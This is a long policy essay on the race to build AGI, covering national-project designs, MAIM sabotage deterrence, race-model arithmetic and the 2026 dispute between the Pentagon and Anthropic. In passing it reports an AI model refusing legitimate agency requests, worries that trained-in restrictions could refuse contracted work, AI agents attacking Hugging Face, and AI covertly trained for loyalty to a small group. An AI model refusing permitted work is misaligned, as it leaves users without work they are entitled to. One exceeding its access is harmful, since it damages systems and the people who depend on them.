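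China's chip policy is further evidence against a sprint to AGI. According to ACS, Donald Trump said that Beijing had largely refused to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted them to develop their own. Chinese manufacturers now have 41% of the domestic market for AI chips, according to the research firm IDC. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would probably have taken every chip it could get. However, Trump is not a neutral source, and a government might want a secure chip supply before starting a sprint.

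Evidence of this kind can go out of date quickly. The Soviet uranium project was also small until Stalin made it a priority. China's government could direct its AI companies at short notice, and an American national project might persuade it to.

### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the Oxford research organization Forethought, compares a merged Western project with several competing ones. Forethought finds it very unclear which would be better and says readers shouldn't be confident that a merger would be good.

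Merging companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic into one national project would end the competition between them. Forethought thinks this may help less than it seems, because teams inside the project could still race each other, as Los Alamos and Livermore did, and regulation could restrain companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, since it leads companies to look for faults in their rivals' models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

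The effect on racing with China could go either way:

1. The project pools the West's computing power and develops AI faster, so the American lead grows.
2. With a longer lead, the project can afford to slow down later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is most valuable.
3. China centralizes too, perhaps more efficiently. It may also try harder to steal the model weights, or hold the project back by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.
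4. The lead shrinks again, possibly to less than it was before the merger.

Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might also slow the merged project. And if Congress had funded it to beat China, the project's leaders would find a pause hard to defend politically, however far ahead they were.

The race model, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, helps show why the third step matters. The relevant enmity is the runner-up's, because the runner-up decides whether to cut its precautions and overtake. A merger removes a close runner-up that could accept losing and leaves a more distant one that might find losing intolerable. If several rivals are close enough to matter, the leader can be only as careful as the most threatening of them allows.

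| Situation | Rival that limits safety | Lead over it | Its enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competing American companies | Another American company | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The same companies under binding safety rules | China | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| One project, and China does not react | China | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| One project, and China centralizes too | China | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

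In the last case China has won back the extra lead, and its enmity has doubled because it thinks the United States has merged its companies in order to dominate. The merger then achieves nothing. It does better than binding rules only if it increases the American lead by a larger proportion than it increases China's enmity. (This assumes that the rules work and do not hold American companies back.)

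Forethought expects a result closer to the last case than to the one before it, but admits it could be wrong. If China had too few chips to compete, centralizing would not help it much, and the American lead would grow.

### Power and security

Forethought's main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power, making a coup easier. There would be no competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing or notice that someone had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to a small group. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI than its leaders. And it would be closer to the government than any of several companies could be, since they would have to share access to the president.

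Careful design could reduce these dangers. A central project might do only the main training and the safety tests, then let private companies adapt and sell models nearly as good as its best. But a government could reverse this policy, whereas competing companies share their products because they would otherwise lose customers. Forethought has not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it.

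A single project might be more secure, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and attacks might start earlier, before its defenses were ready. Forethought therefore thinks a merger would be better at keeping model weights away from terrorists than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

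Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good. This guess depends partly on its view that the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who put the chance much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a longer lead.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

China might attack an American project instead of trying to catch up with it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that every serious attempt to dominate through AI would provoke sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI when they wrote it. They argue that a state that controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, while a state that lost control of it could destroy them, so rivals would have to stop the project in either case.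 If every government expects sabotage, they expect none to attempt domination. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

Attacks on a project could escalate gradually. Spies would find out what it was doing. Hackers or insiders could then quietly spoil its training, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, open cyberattacks could shut down the cooling or the power supply, and missiles could destroy the buildings. Burying the data centers would make construction take three to five times as long, which would give saboteurs years to act.

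Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI mainly because China would detect it and would not wait to see whether it ended in American domination or in disaster. Satellites could easily find a compound in the desert, and many of the project's best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making clear in advance which actions would bring which response, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see enough to be reassured. Governments could also agree not to fortify their data centers, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses.

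The most serious problem with MAIM is the level of security it requires. Barnett and Scher point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that security must be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough for other governments to watch the work and sabotage it. Both conditions are easier to meet while training takes many thousands of chips, though that number may fall. Rendall's co-authors Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became resistant to hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

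History only modestly supports MAIM. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not attack the Soviet program. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's program but decided against it. Governments evidently sometimes let a rival get a weapon that threatens their survival. The parallel is imperfect because the United States already had the weapon in both cases, while MAIM concerns rivals who would have nothing comparable. Deterrence can also be very dangerous even when it works. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

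Adding sabotage to the race model shows when the threat of sabotage would make a leader more careful. Suppose disabling the leader's project is worth *m* to the runner-up on the model's scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for the risk of war. The runner-up will accept second place only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *m*, so the leader's safety level, *s*, must be at least *m*/(1 − *e*). That level must also be no higher than Δ/*e*, or the runner-up will overtake.

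With a lead of 0.3, enmity of 0.5 and *m* = 0.2, any safety level from 0.4 to 0.6 satisfies both conditions. If enmity rises to 0.75, the leader needs a safety level of at least 0.8 to prevent sabotage and at most 0.4 to prevent overtaking, so no level does both. The threat of sabotage therefore gives the leader a reason to be cautious when the rivalry is moderate. When the rivalry is bitter, the leader can avoid an attack only by hiding the project or by giving it up, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope it would.

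### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that advocates of a race make: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care most about survival. The paper does not defend these assumptions, but argues that anyone who accepts them should not want a race, because of three dangers.

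- **War.** If the advantage is decisive, rivals have good reason to attack before the project is finished. Secrecy does not solve this. If China can steal the work, the project helps China to keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.
- **Loss of control.** The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved so fast that no rival could catch up. Researchers would then have very little time to develop new ways of controlling it.
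- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

Both governments should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. Levin and Maas had expected a prisoner's dilemma instead.

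To illustrate a trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman give each side a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table reverses these last two payoffs, which does not fit their definition of the dilemma.) A government that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* then expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections would not have to be very reliable to make a government that confident.

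The best reply is that this result depends on how much a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. If racing alone is worth *v* instead of 2, the government needs to be more than 1/(11 − *v*) confident that the other side is holding back. At *v* = 9 that is 50%. At *v* = 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Officials who are sure they could control superintelligence will set *v* high, and they are also the most likely to want a national project. Changing their minds about the risk of losing control may therefore matter more than improving inspections.

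Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of how a rational government could decide to build superintelligence. The government is 90% sure that it can control superintelligence, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the government holds back. If the government cares only about its own survival, going ahead carries a 10% risk and holding back a 20% risk. It would hold back if an agreement convinced it that the second risk was below 10%.

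Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such an agreement would last. Armed forces want some of the most dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and without a way to check, each side would keep working on them for fear that the other was doing so in secret. Katzke and Futerman answer that the huge data centers superintelligence would need are visible by satellite. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and features built into chips could provide further checks. Katzke and Futerman concede that checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or to train with much less computing power.

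Inspection also works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian products and the economy does not depend on it. AI companies make inspection difficult because they can use the same chips to train the next model and to serve their customers. A national project at a separate government site would be easier to inspect, which would help arms control, provided that the companies did not continue similar work elsewhere.

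### A project with allies

Belfield proposes that the United States build AGI with friendly democracies and private companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which allies helped pay for and Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors in several countries. The American government would make the final decisions, but allies would expect to be consulted and could withdraw.

He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and preventing misuse. The national project ranks first for security, and private companies rank first for feasibility because they already exist. These rankings are his own judgments, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

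The practical case for including allies is strong. The machines that make advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and Taiwan makes the best chips. Allies could threaten to keep these machines and chips for their own project, although East Asian allies also rely on American protection. A project that included the main suppliers would have a clear lead and less need to hurry. Belfield also expects China to be less afraid of a surprise attack, because the United States would have trouble persuading its allies and companies to keep such an attack secret. The partners would already have to tell one another about training runs and risk assessments, and could share an edited version with China.

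Belfield rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, and he suggests that chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to the allied project. To the Chinese government, this could look like a coalition trying to keep China permanently behind. It would lengthen the allies' lead, but might also make China more hostile. Belfield leaves an agreement with China to the last of his five phases, after the partners have built the project and absorbed its competitors. Negotiating earlier would do more to prevent a race.

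Allies would also have reasons for caution. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project scientists and research, and after the war the United States refused to share the bomb with them. The F-35, meanwhile, is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

### Safeguards inside a project

A merger would not by itself make developers careful. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate the risk of losing control as high both for an American national project and for today's lightly regulated companies. They think a national project would be better at keeping dangerous AI from terrorists but would make war more likely. Their institute has long believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and they favor an international halt.

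In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks what would make such a project safer. Her main proposal is that Congress give binding authority to a board of technical experts. The project would need the board's approval before training each new model or expanding what its AI systems could do without permission. Developers would have to make a positive case that each stage was safe before it began. Both leaders and technical staff could start an emergency pause.

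The board would also need to hear bad news early. Developers would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Employees who disagreed could have a representative argue for them without revealing their names. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

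Groves's project had no comparable board, and OpenAI's board got its power only from the company's own rules. A board with a legal mandate would be harder to override, but it would still depend on the president and Congress, who would have created the project to win a race. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project to plan from the start for abandoning its goal, and to have staff preparing for diplomacy and developing ways to verify an agreement. With that staff, the project could at least negotiate if it found the next step too dangerous.

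### Three designs and six Cold War conditions

Proposals for a national project differ in who would own the companies and what the government could order them to do. The table compares three designs with the conditions the nuclear laboratories worked under.

| Cold War condition | State ownership | Contracted consortium | Regulated competing companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One buyer | Yes | No, customers still pay | No |
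| Closed staff | Mostly, through clearances | For secret work | No |
| Secrecy | Yes, except for the sites | For secret work | For weights and methods |
| State control of key inputs | Partly, with allies' help | Partly, through priority orders | Partly, through export controls |
| No civilian market | Only if the government ends sales | No | No |
| Government can bind developers by treaty | Yes, by direct order | Yes, if contracts let it stop the work | Yes, if Congress passes a law |

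State ownership would come closest to recreating the Cold War race. It would restore the single buyer and most of the secrecy and staff controls, making it harder for each side to know how fast the other was working. That kind of ignorance proved expensive during the missile gap. But Belfield thinks nationalization is very unlikely because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet fierce resistance in the courts and Congress. Ending civilian sales would be even harder because technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

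No design for a national project would fully restore the kind of state control over inputs that the Atomic Energy Commission had over fissile material. American officials cannot give orders to Dutch or Taiwanese companies without those companies' governments' help. With that help, control could be tighter than it was for nuclear technology. By Belfield's count, many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

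A contracted consortium, the design closest to the Commission's 2024 recommendation, would restore the fewest useful conditions for the money involved. The companies would still depend on customers and investors, and the government would also be paying them to beat China. This would combine income from coming first with higher enmity, and in the race model both reduce the leader's safety level unless the contracts pay for precautions or let officials stop a training run.

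Government control over the weapons laboratories was the only condition that clearly helped to slow the nuclear race. It allowed governments to stop testing in 1958, and a government can have that control over a company without owning it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers private chemical companies, and international inspectors visit their plants. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply. A treaty could cover regulated AI companies in the same way, without the secrecy and closed staff of a national project, which would make the other side more suspicious.

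China's government could probably enforce such a treaty on its companies with the powers it already uses. It can keep their founders in the country, cancel their sales to foreign buyers and decide which chips they may buy. The American government would first have to settle, in law or by contract, whether it can order a company to stop a training run.

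## US government control over AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the US government fought one AI company in court, considered buying shares in others, and helped many sell their products abroad. There is no public sign that it ordered any AI company to stop or delay a training run.

A government can influence a company by owning its shares or by directing it, which means giving that particular company orders backed by a contract, a law or a threat. It can also regulate, by setting rules for every company in a field, or promote a company by helping it with permits, loans and foreign customers. These forms of influence do not always occur together. The US government owns about a tenth of the chip maker Intel but has very little say in how Intel is run. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated a dismissed chief executive, allegedly under pressure from the White House, although the government owned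 no part of the company.

### Two limits on Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had a version made for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude nor switch the model off, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

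In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits beyond those in the law. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

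Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because other companies sold similar models. Google and OpenAI employees had warned about this in a joint letter that month. In 1942, by contrast, Groves had no alternative as good as DuPont, so he had to appeal to the company's patriotism.

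### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AGI is based on this power. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used another part of the act to make AI developers report their largest training runs. Trump canceled that order in January 2025.

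It is unclear whether the government could have used the act to make Anthropic drop its two limits. The government could have argued that it was ordering a product the military already used, on different terms. But the regulations under the act let a supplier reject an order if the customer will not accept the supplier's usual terms of sale, and Anthropic could have replied that its limits were among those terms. An order to retrain Claude so that it refused fewer requests would have been harder to defend, because a supplier can also reject an order for something it does not sell.

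Hegseth did not use the act, so no court has answered the question. His two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger.

### "Supply chain risk"

Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

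Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have barred Microsoft, a military contractor, from supplying the computing capacity that Anthropic had agreed to buy from it. A company that loses its suppliers of computing power cannot train models, so the announcement was the closest the government came in 2026 to stopping a frontier AI company's work. Hegseth made it to punish Anthropic for its stance in a contract dispute.

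The government soon retreated from the literal wording. Its lawyers said in court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also claimed that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, and later explained that it had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception to the limits. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press. Yet on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that they were "very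 close".

Federal agencies, including the Treasury and NASA, began to drop Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and the company feared it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

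This gave AI companies a new incentive to race, because a company that kept a restriction it considered necessary for safety lost a customer to a competitor that reached an agreement. Anthropic withstood the loss, and its revenue kept growing. But a court had suspended the measures by late March, so its sales are weak evidence of what the full penalties would have done.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued the government in California on March 9. The case went to Rita Lin, the judge in xAI's suit against OpenAI. On August 27 she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment, without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misused the law he cited, which Congress wrote to keep an "adversary" from sabotaging military systems.

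By then the government had largely given up the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military had installed it. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin found this distrust hard to believe, because the government was also discussing work with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

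Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander does need to know before an operation whether the software will work.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Challenges under that law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during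 a war. On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also reports.

The second law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the contract allowed. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought they made no difference under this law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its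 public advocacy, had prompted the designation. Lin had concluded that the advocacy prompted it.

Katsas's concern has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because its training and safeguards were not designed for that agency's work. Anthropic had to fix this. However, the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and would probably notice refusals in ordinary tasks. The majority's reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic, since every leading company trains its models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could make the same threat to any of them.

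Both rulings were in force in the autumn. The Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but Lin's permanent injunction still blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018.

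The government showed that it could stop buying from Anthropic and make the company's other customers nervous, but it did not get Anthropic to accept the two uses.

### The government as shareholder

The administration has taken shares in 41 companies, from small mining firms to Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In August 2025, the government became Intel's largest shareholder by converting grants it had promised for chip factories into about 10% of the company. But Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the directors on most matters. By April 2026 the stake was worth $36 billion, $27 billion more than it had cost, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

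Trump and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, have both proposed that the government own shares in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the possibility in June. In July, the press reported that Sam Altman had discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI. He suggested that other leading AI companies give a similar share to a government-run fund, so that the public could benefit from AI's growth.

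In late November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct. The White House had allegedly lobbied hard for his return, and Trump called him essential to keeping ahead of China in AI. The next day Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, though he had not raised the idea with the company, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*.

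NDTV Profit's *'Should Take Seriously'* reports that White House officials said people should take his remark seriously, and that Nvidia's shares rose nearly 5%. It is unclear how a deal would work, since Nvidia has received no grants to convert. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) conceded that this would not be free-market capitalism, "but that ship has long since sailed".

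### What a shareholding does to the government's incentives

A shareholding gives the government a financial interest in which company wins the race, and how soon. If the government owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a proposed rule would delay the company's next model and cut its share price by 20%, the government would lose $20 billion on its stake by adopting the rule. Critics of the existing stakes worry about this kind of conflict of interest.

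The conflict already exists to some extent, because the federal government taxes corporate profits at 21% and loses revenue when companies earn less. But taxes depend on profits already earned, while a share price also reflects profits that investors expect years from now, and those expectations are the main reason AI companies are valuable. A fall in the share price is also immediate and public, and an administration that has boasted of its gains on Intel would have to explain the loss.

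Shares in a single company give the government a reason to favor that company over its competitors. In Altman's version, a fund would hold the same percentage of every leading American company. The government would then have much less reason to favor one of them, and could insist on precautions that slowed them all equally. But it would still lose money if they all slowed down, and more if Chinese companies then took their customers, so the fund would add to the government's interest in the race with China.

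The US government also has a financial interest in chip sales to its rival. A January 2026 rule let Nvidia and others sell certain AI chips to China if the government received a share of the proceeds, estimated at 15 to 20% according to Mint. Export controls are supposed to protect the American lead, but the government now receives money from sales that reduce it. In the model, if China's enmity is 0.5 and chip sales cut the US lead over China from 0.2 to 0.15, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The effect has probably been small so far, because China has refused most of the chips.

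### Promises without penalties

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

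An external auditor could still be useful in a race, because each company would find it easier to be careful if it knew that its competitors were careful too, and an independent auditor is more believable than a press release. This works only if auditors publish enough for competitors to judge and if companies that fail face consequences, which the accord does not require. The conditions that Delaware attached to OpenAI's restructuring are stronger because they give a committee legal authority to halt a release.

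Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which he presented as following from the accord, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the beginning of February 2027. It will consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

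The force is unlikely to recommend strong controls. Its charter leaves managing risks mainly to the industry and asks for improvements under the government's existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Hegseth, a member, and Michael, a vice chair, both fought Anthropic over its limits and will help write the report. The force will look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, a modest but useful subject after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An agency could later take over the force's work.

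Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. He said "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the United States deal with the other risks. He promised to promote AI and safety together, as the government had done with aviation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Aviation is an awkward precedent because Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's dual role. The agency had both promoted and regulated aviation for decades, but in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed and killed 110 people, Congress removed its duty to promote the industry because that duty conflicted with safety. Congress had reached a similar conclusion about nuclear power in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave reactor regulation to a separate agency.

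### National champions

In November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions". Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* lists Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies expected to be named. This made Anthropic a candidate for one department's help in selling abroad. Less than two months earlier, a court had upheld a different department's decision to treat the company as a security risk.

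On November 16 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies under the program the Journal had described. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that industry submitted 78 applications and that 19 companies lead the chosen groups, some leading more than one. Each group offers foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data tools, models, security and applications. The government promotes the packages, but selection does not guarantee sales.

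The chosen groups get faster decisions on export licenses and priority access to federal financing, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. These benefits are worth more when licenses are harder to get. The same day, Commerce tightened its rules on advanced chips for foreign data centers that might supply large amounts of computing power to companies in restricted countries. It also extended license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

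This combination lets officials influence companies without ordering them to do anything, because a company waiting for a license has good reason not to displease them. Officials could make safety a condition of their help, but the program's stated aims are to expand foreign markets and support American technological leadership, and both favor companies that move quickly.

### What could stop a training run

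The government's powers look weaker when the question is whether they could make a company stop.

| Instrument | Type | Binding on the company? | Could it stop a training run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act orders | Direction | Yes, within limits no court has settled for AI | Not directly, though priority orders could divert chips |
| Supply chain designation | Direction | For Pentagon work | No, but the wider boycott that Lin blocked might have |
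| Minority shareholding | Ownership | Only as far as the shares carry votes | No |
| Chip export rules | Regulation | Yes | Only abroad, by withholding chips |
| White House Accord | Voluntary rules | No | Only if the company's own board decides to |
| Export program | Promotion | No | No |

The Defense Production Act is meant to increase companies' production, and the supply chain laws protect the government as a customer. Neither gives the government much authority over a model that a company trains for itself and has not yet sold. The government would need a new law to have clear power to order a halt, and several of the companies have requested one.

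### The argument over nationalization

Altman, who had proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015, said in 2026 that it might be better if a government project built AGI. The main argument for nationalization is accountability, which Hegseth also invoked when he defended the Pentagon's position by complaining of "unelected tech executives." A public owner could also keep the profits for everyone and pause development without losing investors.

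Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argues against government control of AI. He has long held that inventors should normally be free to experiment without asking permission. On that view, a state monopoly would lose the variety of approaches that competing companies try, and officials would decide who could use the results.

The dispute over Claude supports the case for private ownership on one important point. As a private company with a right to free speech, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and then sue it. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, the engineers could have objected or resigned, but nobody could have kept the two limits in place against Hegseth's orders. Advocates of public ownership can reply that an independent civilian agency could own the models instead, but that would help only if the president could not dismiss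 the agency's leaders for refusing him.

The government would almost certainly need a new law to nationalize an AI company, and the Constitution would require it to pay the owners fairly. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally let the government take over some private property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953.

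Nationalization would also change the race less than its supporters hope if the government itself wanted to hurry. It would remove investors and customers from the decision about whether to pause and leave it to officials. In autumn 2026, the official in charge of AI policy, Clayton, had already ruled out a pause.

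## Public shareholders and decisions to slow down, 2026

Clayton opposed a pause and there was no clear law for ordering one, so AI companies had to decide for themselves in 2026 whether to slow down. In November, Anthropic began to answer to public shareholders as well. Eleven days after its shares started trading, it announced that it would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

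### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. The next day, Anthropic (2026) raised the number to 980 million and the price to $83. The banks managing the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million. Buyers paid $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares.

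Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chip maker TSMC. All seven sell chips, memory or computing power, so they generally profit when AI companies train larger models.

Before the sale, *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, which would make the company the most valuable public benefit corporation in the world. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News).

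Anthropic has promised to spend much more than it raised. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* gives a figure of $750 billion for its cloud liabilities. The two November sales brought in $117.6 billion, less than a sixth of that. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June commentary, lists some of the contracts. They include more than $100 billion over ten years for Amazon's cloud and chips, and a reported $200 billion over five years for Google's, which Reuters could not verify. Anthropic will have to pay most of these bills from future revenue.

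### Who can decide to slow down

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide | Share in profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, other investors | One vote per share, together at most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
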